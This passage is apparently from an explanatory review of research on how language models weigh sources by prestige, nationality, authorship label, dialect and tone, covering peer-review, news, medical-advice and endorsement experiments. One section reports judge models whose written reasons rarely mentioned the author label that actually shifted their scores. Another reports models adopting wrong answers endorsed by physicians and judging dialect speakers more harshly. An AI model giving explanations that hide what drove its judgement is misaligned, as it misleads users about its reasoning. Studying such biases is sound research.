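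The preferences models state about sources are a poor guide to the choices they make. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Mini to compare 60 news outlets two at a time, the outlets' winning percentages had a standard deviation of 29 points, about the most that a fixed ranking can produce. When the model chose between articles, the standard deviation was 18 points. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and actual preferences in 195 combinations of model and source type. The stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger in 139 combinations, and in the opposite direction in 38.

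When the contents are equivalent, a source name can have a high winning percentage even if the model only slightly prefers it. Khan and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so a model that gave one journal a 51 percent chance would choose it every time. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' study, the models already had their own answers, so a slight preference for a source was not enough to decide the outcome. This may be why the popularity and reliability of real news sites hardly affected how far the models revised their answers.

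### The AllSides articles

Khan and colleagues tested whether names still mattered when the contents differed, using articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model saw one article of each kind and chose, on the basis of journalistic standards, which one it would publish. The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles.

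Showing the outlets' names changed the mix of articles the models chose, and swapping the names changed it again. Most models favored articles labeled with a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name, including articles that actually came from right-leaning outlets. The smaller models in several families chose more evenly. An auditor who looked only at the normal version of the test might have concluded that the models preferred left-leaning content, when much of the preference was for the outlets.

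Khan and colleagues did not measure how accurate the outlets were, so their results can't show whether this preference was excessive. Even if the preferred outlets were more accurate, that would justify only part of the preference, because the prompt defined a good article as "well-written, informative, and unbiased", and a model can judge the quality of the writing from the article itself. An outlet's name is more useful for judging what the text cannot show, such as whether an editor checked the quotations.

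### Authors from different countries, and other models

Germani and Spitale tested models on opinions instead of facts. Four models each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1.

Average agreement was above 90 percent when the prompt named no author. This is partly because each statement was a model's answer about which position is right, and models trained on similar text tend to give similar answers. Agreement was lower on Taiwan, where DeepSeek Reasoner gave statements written by Grok 2 an average rating of 56 percent.

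Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings by 6.2 points across all topics. On international politics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's 4.5-point drop was not statistically significant.

Some individual cases were much more extreme. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favor of universal public healthcare similarly fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author was described as American, because the statement did not fit the American system.

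Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judged whether a statement matched the views expected of someone of that nationality. That is a different mistake from ranking Chinese people as less credible, and the other results support their interpretation. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. On the environment, the researchers saw no penalty for Chinese authors. The order of nationalities changed with the topic, so these results support the first premise but not the second.

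The mistake can be just as harmful to the author. In many factual disputes, it also means doubting a claim because it goes against what the speaker's side usually says, when that is often a reason to give the claim extra weight. For example, if a Chinese official admitted that a Chinese vaccine worked poorly, the official's nationality would make the admission more believable.

Attributing statements to another model changed ratings very little, lowering them by 0.3 to 0.9 points in three models and raising o3-mini's by 0.6. The University of Zurich's news article about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, quotes Spitale as saying that this suggests "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". That is a strong description of a change of less than one point, especially since the same three models also rated statements slightly lower when they were attributed to "a person".

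*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found larger effects when models judged answers by people and other models. They most favored answers labeled as written by an expert, followed by a human, a language model and an unknown author. Their written reasons rarely mentioned the label. On one set of tests, Gemma-3-27B never mentioned it and Qwen3-235B mentioned it 5 percent of the time. This supports the fifth premise, because a user reading those reasons would think the model had judged only the content.

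### What counts as excess when a source has no record

The fourth premise is hard to test with invented sources. The Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights has never recorded anything, so nobody can compare its weight with its record. An auditor could use the record of similar sources instead. Suppose exactly one of two conflicting tables is right, the two seem equally likely at first, and their sources have reliabilities $q_x$ and $q_y$ and make mistakes independently. The odds on table A should then be

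$$\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \frac{q_x}{1-q_x} \times \frac{1-q_y}{q_y}$$

Suppose registries get birth dates right 95 percent of the time and social media users 70 percent. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the registry has an 89 percent chance of being the right one, which justifies a preference of 39 points above an even split. By this standard, Gemma-3-4B's preference of 3.4 points for agencies over social media users would be much too weak. For two newspapers that are right 90 and 85 percent of the time, the justified preference is only 11 points. These rates are illustrative, and an auditor would have to measure the real ones separately for each kind of fact. But the example shows that a strong preference for institutions is not excessive in itself.

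Some changes in weight are mistakes whatever the rates are. Repeating a user's post in a prompt doesn't make the user more reliable, and giving an outlet's age instead of its founding date doesn't make the outlet less reliable. These mistakes show that models use sources badly, but they don't always favor the powerful, since repetition helped the social media user against the government.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions with known answers and told them that a source had picked a wrong option. The models did much worse when the source was an expert than when the prompt contained irrelevant text of similar length, so they were giving up correct answers they could find on their own. These errors matter, but they do not prove that the models trust experts too much overall, since real experts are usually right. The wording may also have affected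 the results, because the prompt said that a student "guessed" and that the other sources "chose".

The most direct way to test for excess is to give an invented source a track record. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the records of two disagreeing sources, Kimi-K2.6's choices moved by 88 points, Grok 4.3's by 73, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6. All four models could identify the source with the better record at least 98 percent of the time. But these sources did not differ in rank, and Schuster and colleagues gave their ranked sources no track records. An auditor could combine the two designs by giving the registry a poor record and the social media user a good one. A model that recognized that the user had the better record and still sided with the registry would be treating the registry's rank as a criterion.

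## The same research under more and less prestigious names

Experimenters swapped the names on research papers to test human reviewers long before they did so with language models. In one experiment, a finance journal sent reviewers a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Each reviewer saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's or neither. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports that 23 percent of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48 percent when they saw no name and 65 percent when they saw Inoua's.

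Other experiments on people found weaker or less consistent effects. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, randomly hid authors' identities from referees at the American Economic Review. This lowered acceptance rates for authors at universities just below the top and at nonacademic institutions, but hardly affected those at top-ranked or low-ranked universities. Andrew Tomkins and colleagues had reviewers assess 500 computer-science papers with and without authors' names, and those who saw the names were more likely to accept papers from top-ranked universities. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have questioned that experiment's methods. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little sign of such a preference in reviews of abstracts.

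### One paper, four universities

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, ran this kind of test on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. They took ten recent papers from the journal PNAS and replaced the authors with one of 40 invented names at one of four real universities. Two were prestigious, Harvard and Stanford, and two were less prestigious universities in the same states, Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus. The model had recognized who had written six of the papers, so the researchers reworded titles and abstracts until it no longer did.

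As editor, the model scored each paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As specialist reviewer, it gave another score, wrote comments and made a recommendation. The researchers ran each combination of name, university and paper 50 times with each of the five prompts. Including a small set of anonymous versions, these runs produced 402,500 responses.

Naming a less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by about 1.0 percent and the reviewer's by 0.6 percent, both less than a point on the 100-point scale. The editor's penalty ranged from 0.5 percent in the physical sciences to 1.7 percent in the social sciences, and it remained statistically significant in all three fields after correction for the number of tests. The reviewer also recommended rejection more often, 7.2 percent of the time instead of 6.7 percent, but this effect was less certain because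 it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The editor's rejection rate hardly changed, but few of the decisions seem to have been close. The rate was almost exactly 10 percent, which suggests that the model rejected one of the ten papers nearly every time and the other nine almost never.

Gender made little difference overall, but women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. The gap differed by 1.6 percentage points in rejection recommendations and 0.6 percent in the reviewer's scores, and both differences remained significant after the correction. The gap within Bridgewater State and Stanislaus was not significant on its own, so women there may not have done worse than the men.

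Even authors at less prestigious universities seem to have done slightly better than anonymous ones. In the researchers' regression, naming a man at a prestigious university lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 points, and naming one at a less prestigious university lowered it by 1.2. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 50 anonymous responses per paper for each prompt. In the human experiment with Smith and Inoua, by contrast, the unknown name did worse than no name.

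Howell and colleagues did not have people review the same papers, so they cannot say whether the model is more or less sensitive to prestige than human reviewers. The gap of more than 40 points between Smith and Inoua is not a fair comparison, because it came from an extreme contrast in fame and a paper that nearly half of the anonymous reviewers wanted to reject. The PNAS papers had already passed peer review and were far from borderline.

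The model is also old. The researchers collected its responses between December 2024 and February 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. They cite an audit in which nine models reviewing machine-learning papers also showed a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions, so the effect is probably not limited to GPT-4o-mini, but the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

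### Recommending papers with swapped records

Newer models also respond to academic standing when they recommend papers. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a research question and ten computer-science papers, and asked which paper best answered the question. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indexes. An author's h-index is like a journal's h5-index, but covers all of the author's papers.

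The researchers then swapped these records between high-ranking and low-ranking papers without changing the titles or abstracts. In one set, a sentiment analysis paper that had 767 citations and appeared at a leading conference exchanged records with one that had 60 citations and appeared at a minor venue. In a separate condition, they gave middle-ranking papers inflated records.

Across 17,898 usable responses, swapping the records changed 39.2 percent of recommendations. The rate ranged from 22.4 percent for GPT-5.4 to 63.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The overall rate includes responses to prompts that told the models to ignore prestige. With a neutral prompt, it was 44.2 percent.

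Some recommendations would have changed anyway, because the models ran with their usual randomness and answered each prompt only once. With the inflated records, 21.7 percent of recommendations changed, either by chance or because of the inflation. Chance alone therefore probably accounts for no more than 21.7 points of the change seen after the swap, which leaves at least 17.5 points for the swap itself.

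The direction of the changes is less clear than their number. The table groups papers by their real standing and shows how recommendations were spread across them.

| Real standing of the paper | Real records | Inflated middle records | Swapped records | Share of candidates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 52.1% | 49.1% | 32.5% | 30% |
| Middle | 20.8% | 22.8% | 29.0% | 30% |
| Low | 11.8% | 12.0% | 20.2% | 20% |
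| Recent | 15.3% | 16.1% | 18.3% | 20% |

High-ranking papers lost nearly 20 points when given poor records, so the models did use the records. But low-ranking papers given excellent records gained only 8.4 points, about as much as middle-ranking papers, which kept their own records. Only 40.9 percent of the changed recommendations moved to a paper with a higher authority score. Models that weigh both content and standing could behave this way, because they may rate a middling paper with an average record above a weak paper with an excellent one.

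With the inflated records, 68.2 percent of the changes moved toward higher authority, which Jinadu and colleagues consider direct evidence of attraction to prestige. But the overall effect was small, as the share of recommendations going to middle-ranking papers rose by only two points.

### Venue, affiliation and country

To find out which parts of a record mattered, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot with three small models. Each model saw ten entries with the same title and abstract but different records, and chose one. From these choices the researchers built the authority score:

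$$\alpha = 0.353\,V + 0.292\,H_{\text{med}} + 0.187\,H_{\text{max}} + 0.137\,C + 0.031\,A$$

Here $V$ is the prestige of the venue, $H_{\text{med}}$ and $H_{\text{max}}$ are the median and highest h-index among the authors, $C$ is the citation count and $A$ is the prestige of the authors' affiliations, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Venue had the largest weight and affiliation had almost none. The weights are relative, and all five measures together predicted the models' choices only slightly better than chance. The researchers did not estimate separate weights for the larger models, such as GPT-5.4.

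The tiny weight for affiliation is compatible with the result from Howell and colleagues, although Jinadu and colleagues present it as a contradiction. In the peer-review prompts, the university was the only sign of prestige apart from whatever the model inferred from the author's name. In the recommendation prompts, it appeared beside four other signs, and the regression measured only what it added to them. A university's name may add little information about a researcher whose h-index is printed next to it. The effect on review scores was also small, and a 1 percent change in a score would seldom alter which of ten papers came first.

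*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) varied venue and affiliation in the same experiment. Four models gave scores from 0 to 10 to candidates for scholarships, research jobs, loans, grants and policy projects. Publishing in *Nature* instead of *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits, raised a candidate's score by 1.94 points. Coming from MIT instead of the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador raised it by 0.34. Affiliation still affected scores when the models could see a venue, but much less than the venue did.

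These scores were for people, though, and a paper in Nature is an achievement as well as a label, so a selection committee would have good reason to give it some weight.

Another of their experiments tried to separate a university's prestige from its country. It used MIT, the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), Framingham State University in the United States and Guayaquil. With each name standing for its average score, the two effects are

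$$\text{prestige} = \frac{(\text{MIT} + \text{UNAM}) - (\text{Framingham} + \text{Guayaquil})}{2}$$

$$\text{country} = \frac{(\text{MIT} + \text{Framingham}) - (\text{UNAM} + \text{Guayaquil})}{2}$$

The experiment shows that both prestige and country affected the scores, but it doesn't establish which had the larger effect. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters more because its effect was 0.185 points and the country effect was 0.126. The difference between the two effects equals UNAM's score minus Framingham's, which was 0.058, with a 95 percent interval from −0.072 to 0.186, which includes zero.

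Venue prestige does not matter in every task. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models factual claims, many with a citation attached, and varied the prestige of the cited venue over four levels. Adding a citation of any kind raised the models' error rates overall, but the rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between levels of prestige and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige.

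One explanation is that a model checking a single claim has no other source to compare it with, whereas a model choosing among ten papers has to rank them. An error rate that combines true and false claims could also hide an effect of prestige, because a model that trusted prestigious journals more would make fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones.

### Endorsements from students and physicians

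A person's rank can affect a model's answers even when no paper is involved. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by a line saying that someone thought the answer was, for example, B. The person had one of four levels of expertise, and the endorsed answer was sometimes wrong.

The table shows the change in accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on a set of medical exam questions. Without endorsements, the model answered 54.3 percent correctly.

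| Who endorsed the answer | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

Higher-ranking endorsers had more influence, and the researchers found the same general pattern across models and subjects. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, this model also became more confident on average.

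Whether the model trusts physicians too much depends on how often physicians are right. With these figures, listening to the physician improves overall accuracy if the physician is right more than 48 percent of the time, since $35.6/(38.1+35.6)$ is about 0.48. A qualified doctor would presumably do better than that on a medical exam. Mammen and colleagues did not measure how often real physicians or students answer these questions correctly, so their experiment cannot show how much deference would be too much.

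The results for first-year students are harder to defend. When a student endorsed the right answer, the model did worse than with no endorsement. Two of Google's Gemma models also lost 8 to 9 points when a first-year student was right and gained slightly when the student was wrong. Moving away from the student's answer makes sense only if students do worse than random guessing, so it would be a penalty for low rank that no plausible track record could justify. However, the models may have picked up a convention from textbooks, which often present a student's answer in order to correct it.

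The researchers also looked for this deference inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed correct answers written in the style of an expert or a beginner, with no titles attached, and calculated the average difference between the two styles. When they subtracted that difference from the models' activity during medical questions, a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered accuracy less. The result suggests that models process an expert's title and an expert's way of writing in partly the same way.

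### When rank and competence conflict

If models treat rank only as a proxy for competence, they should go by competence when the two conflict. Barkett (2026) tested this in a Columbia University master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, by adapting a classic experiment from expectation states theory. Two models each rated how positive a film review was. Each then saw a description of its partner and the partner's rating, and could revise its own. Barkett counted how often each model moved its rating toward its partner's.

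In some trials, one model was described as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and others were GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that Barkett treats as less capable.

| Pair | Ranks given | First model moved | Second model moved |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
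| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Rank alone produced a 35-point gap between identical models. The gap almost disappeared when the weaker model had the higher rank, and Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh rank.

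The figures support a narrower conclusion. When the two different models had equal rank, they moved toward each other about equally often, so the difference in capability did not create a hierarchy by itself. GPT-3.5-turbo moved in 74 to 78 percent of trials at every rank. Descriptions of rank may not affect it, in which case making it senior would change nothing even if it were the better judge of film reviews.

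Mixed pairs may also have moved their ratings more because they disagreed more. Two copies of one model will often give the same first rating, so neither has a different rating to move toward. A single rating also gave each model little evidence of its partner's competence. A fairer test of the conflict would show each model how often its partner had been right before.

### How much a prestigious name is worth

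The main objection to calling these effects bias is that venues, citations and universities provide real information about quality. Howell and colleagues reply that their papers had identical content, so prestige carried no information about the work. This is true within the experiment, because the researchers assigned the universities at random. But the model could not tell that the assignment was random, and a paper's text does not show everything that matters, such as how carefully a laboratory recorded its data. Like other label swaps, the experiment shows that the name caused the difference in scores, but not that the difference was unreasonable.

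A standard formula shows how large a reasonable difference would be. Let $x$ be the score a reviewer would give from the text alone, and let $w$ be the reliability of such scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences in quality. If papers from a certain type of university have an average quality of $\mu$, and quality varies equally within each type, the best estimate of a paper's quality is

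$$\hat{q} = w\,x + (1-w)\,\mu$$

Two papers with the same text should then differ by $(1-w)(\mu_H - \mu_L)$, where $H$ and $L$ stand for more and less prestigious universities. Suppose papers from more prestigious universities are 5 points better on average. If $w$ is 0.8, the justified gap is 1 point, slightly more than the penalty in the editor's scores. If $w$ is 0.95, the justified gap is a quarter of a point, and most of the editor's penalty would be excess reliance.

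A model that sees only abstracts has less information, so the formula allows it to rely more on venue and citations. This weakens the claim by Jinadu and colleagues that any change in recommendation is bias by definition. But their prompt asked which paper best addressed a question, and a citation count is weak evidence of whether a paper is on topic.

None of these studies of models compared the weight models gave a venue, citation count or university with how well it predicts a paper's soundness. Howell and colleagues compared a model's assumptions about careers with real figures. They had GPT-4.1-nano write 8,000 CVs for their invented authors, and it gave tenure to 54.6 percent of the men and 31.1 percent of the women. The national figures are 53.7 and 40.8 percent, so the model's 23.5-point gap is about 11 points wider than the real one. The model also gave tenure more often to academics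 at prestigious universities, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. This is the right kind of comparison, but it concerns tenure instead of the quality of papers, and a different model wrote the reviews.

The evidence on human reviewers is more direct. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025), by Tim Pleskac and colleagues, reports a field experiment on 530 submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making. Reviewers who knew the authors' identities were no better at predicting the quality of the talks than reviewers who did not, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting which submissions would eventually be published.

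The experiment was a favorable test for names. The two review systems agreed on only 40 percent of the top-rated submissions, and UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), a news item about the study, reports Pleskac as saying that variation between reviewers was by far the largest effect. When scores are that noisy, $w$ is low and the formula leaves more room for a useful name to help. Measuring success by eventual publication could also make names look more useful, because journal reviewers may themselves favor well-known authors. Names still added little, which suggests they carried little extra information about those submissions.

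The result may not carry over to venues and citation counts, which reflect other people's judgments of the paper itself. To measure how much evidence those provide, an auditor would again need an outcome that does not depend on prestige. Replication results would be a better choice than later citations, which depend on prestige because famous authors attract them more easily. This would only work if researchers did not select papers for replication because the papers were famous.

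## Dialect, formality and how far a writer is believed

Sociolinguists study how people react to ways of speaking with the matched-guise test, in which one speaker delivers the same message in two languages, dialects or accents. Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the test in a 1960 experiment in Montreal. Decressac (2026) recounts in *Who gets believed* that bilingual speakers recorded a passage once in English and once in French. Listeners, including French speakers, thought they were hearing different people and rated the English voices higher on traits such as intelligence and ambition.

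This is a label-swap test in which the label is the wording or voice. But Lambert's listeners rated the speakers, not the truth of what they said. People can think a speaker is uneducated and still believe a report that the speaker's car was stolen, so a low intelligence rating is at most indirect evidence about credibility.

### From Montreal to language models

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation replaced "be" with "am". They put each version into prompts such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities of various adjectives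 as the next word. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4.

GPT-4 linked speakers of African American English most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the top adjectives were all flattering, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". An audit that only changed which group the prompt named would have missed this prejudice. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more of the hidden prejudice, and training on human feedback had no clear effect on it.

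Each of eight features of the dialect, such as "finna" for the near future, evoked the stereotypes in the models on its own, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects or nonstandard English could explain the results, and concluded that it could not.

African American English also affected the models' decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

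These verdicts don't show that a model finds the defendant less credible, because a tweet about a bad dream contains nothing for a court to believe or doubt. The model could convict because it associates the dialect with crime. The word "suspicious" is also ambiguous, since it can describe someone who distrusts others or someone whom others distrust. Hofmann and colleagues cite a human experiment that comes closer to measuring credibility, in which people judged a Black speaker who was giving an alibi. They found the speaker less trustworthy, more criminal and less educated when the alibi was in African American English.

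### Dialect in newer models

Dialect still affects how more recent models rate people's writing. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate each tweet in 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models gave the African American English versions worse ratings. The gap grew when both versions appeared in the same prompt, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects.

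The side-by-side result is relevant to any system that weighs two conflicting accounts, because such a system also receives both together. But the 12 traits did not include honesty or accuracy, so the experiment does not show which account a model would rate as more credible.

Other studies measure other outcomes. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score answers to help train other models. The reward models often gave African American English lower scores than equivalent mainstream English, and their accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4 percent lower on average for the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models label a post's sentiment the same way in both dialects. Translating a post to make a matched pair can change its meaning as well as its dialect, so the study compared each original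 post with a version translated back into the dialect, and kept the posts for which a model gave both versions the same label. Between 13 and 48 percent of those posts, depending on the model, still got a different label in standard English.

Some studies test whether a system acts on a message. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that AI agents handling email completed fewer tasks when the request was in a dialect, even when they had retrieved the right evidence. The requests used dialect features as densely as any speaker is known to, so the study tested a worst case. The agents may have misunderstood the requests rather than doubted them.

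Misunderstanding a dialect can affect how credible a claim seems, even without distrust of the writer. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) rewrites claims in African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Singlish and Jamaican Patois to test whether software can still match them to existing fact-checks. If the software misses the match, a true claim in Nigerian Pidgin is judged without the fact-check that would have confirmed it.

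In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real users' writing instead of translations. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and added a question to the end of each, such as whether a symptom needed medical attention. They compared how Llama 3 and Qwen3 answered different groups of users. Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and white users on a little under half of the medical questions.

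Across all the medical questions, the models were more likely to tell Black users to seek care, which is hard to describe as taking their symptoms less seriously, though the advice could still be wrong. The design exaggerates how often answers change in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. The earlier conversations differed in topic as well as style, so the models may have responded to the topics.

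### Patient messages

A model's medical advice tests whether it believes a patient more directly than its rating of the patient's intelligence does, because the model has to act on the patient's report to give advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited 208 messages from cancer cases and a Reddit health forum in ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They gave the messages to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, all of which are now old. Another model read each answer and recorded whether it told the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician or get a test or other resource.

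The table shows the results for managing at home. Because models' answers vary from run to run, the researchers subtracted the changes they saw when they reran the original messages. "Less care" means the model switched to recommending home management, and the last column counts the switches that clinicians' answers showed to be wrong.

| Edit to the message | Advice changed (points) | Less care (points) | Wrongly less care (points) |
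|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Colorful language, such as "wow" and "really", did the most harm. Typos also changed the advice, but the increase in switches to recommending less care was not statistically significant.

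If the first two columns are both shares of all messages, most changes caused by typos and hesitant language were toward more care, while nearly all changes caused by lowercase were toward less. A general distrust of people who write badly would not produce this pattern, since typos and missing capitals both look careless. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the results as brittleness, not as an effect in a consistent direction.

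Their second experiment supports that description. They had models diagnose 1,333 cases, some presented as conversations, and every edit lowered accuracy by about 5 to 9 points. In three of the four formats, extra spaces lowered accuracy at least as much as typos did. The researchers use both to represent patients with limited English or little technical skill, but extra spaces reveal very little about who wrote a message. Unfamiliar formatting is a more likely cause of the lower accuracy than a judgment about the writer.

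The colorful messages are the most likely to have affected how far the model believed patients, because it might take the exclamations as a sign of exaggeration. But they may also have made patients sound more cheerful. On the researchers' measure of sentiment, where lower scores are more negative, the colorful cancer messages scored −0.63 and the originals −0.74. Asking the model how severe it thought the symptoms were, before asking for advice, would help to separate doubt from a change in tone.

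In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared models with 36 medical students on colorful and hesitant versions of the same kinds of messages. They report that the models were more sensitive to style than the students. They measured this using mutual information, which is higher when the answer to the original message better predicts the answer to the edited one.

This measure also depends on how often a judge answers yes. Of two perfectly consistent judges, one who answers yes half the time scores 1 bit, while one who answers yes 2 percent of the time scores 0.14 bits. The models almost never recommended home management and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so they would have scored low even if style had made no difference. The share of cases in which each judge's answer changed would be a fairer comparison.

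### Confident and hesitant wording

How confident a statement sounds affects whether models accept it. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) gave models medical cases along with an incorrect opinion. GPT-4o's accuracy fell when the opinion was assertive, and Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to both the tone and the expertise of the person giving it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that models grading answers marked them down for phrases expressing certainty, and especially doubt, rather than judging only correctness.

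Guan measured belief directly, in an experiment on what happens when a trusted expert admits ignorance. Six models answered as particular survey participants and rated their confidence in a scientific or religious belief from 1 to 7. Guan then told them that an expert who shared the belief had said either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery" about how it worked.

For scientific beliefs, "unknown" lowered the models' confidence by 0.61 to 1.24 points and "mystery" lowered it by 1.01 to 1.58. For religious beliefs, "unknown" lowered it by 0.12 to 0.63 points, while "mystery" hardly changed it. In the original study, either wording lowered people's confidence in religious beliefs by 0.61 points. Guan also asked three of the models for the rating twice without mentioning an expert, and the rating changed by no more than 0.13 points.

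The wording therefore changed how far the models believed something, more than it had for people. But the two phrases differ slightly in meaning. "Unknown" suggests that someone may yet find the answer, while "mystery" can suggest that nobody will, which is a bigger admission for a scientist to make. A matched pair of dialect sentences would not have this problem.

### Relevance, references and neutral tone

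*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that adding scientific references to a web page or making it sound more objective usually did not make it more persuasive to models. Both changes should have helped if models treated formality as a standard of evidence. The researchers collected web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and showed models one paragraph arguing for yes and one arguing for no. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

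The researchers then edited the paragraphs and compared the effect of each edit with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding references or rewriting in a neutral tone left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding a line at the top to say that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

This counts against the idea that models reward whatever looks scholarly. But it is not reassuring, because references can be real evidence, while a line announcing the topic is not. Some of the relevance edits may also have worked by making the text clearer. One added a sentence stating the paragraph's position, and a model is unlikely to adopt a position it can't identify. A model made the style edits, as in Lai's rewriting of gossip, so they may have changed more than the style.

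The finding has held up only in part. Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and other details of the source, so their results do not conflict with later evidence that source names matter. The experiments on assertive opinions and on "unknown" and "mystery" conflict with a broad claim that models ignore style, but they do not show that style matters more than relevance, because none of them varied both. The five models that Wan and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are long out of date.

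A rerun on current models could use a finer measure than the win rate, which counts a narrow preference the same as a strong one. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asks a model for the probability of a hypothesis after each new piece of evidence and computes

$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \log\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability after the $k$th piece. A rise from 50 to 60 percent and one from 90 to 93 percent both give a weight of about 0.4. Running this on the same finding with and without references, or in formal and informal English, would show how much the wording itself is worth to the model.

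### When wording is evidence

By Bayes' rule, a phrase should multiply the odds that a report is true by its frequency in true reports divided by its frequency in false ones. If a manager hedges in 20 percent of correct reports and 50 percent of incorrect ones, a hedge multiplies the odds by 0.4, and a listener who was 80 percent confident should drop to about 62 percent. A model that lowers its confidence when this manager says "I think" is using evidence properly.

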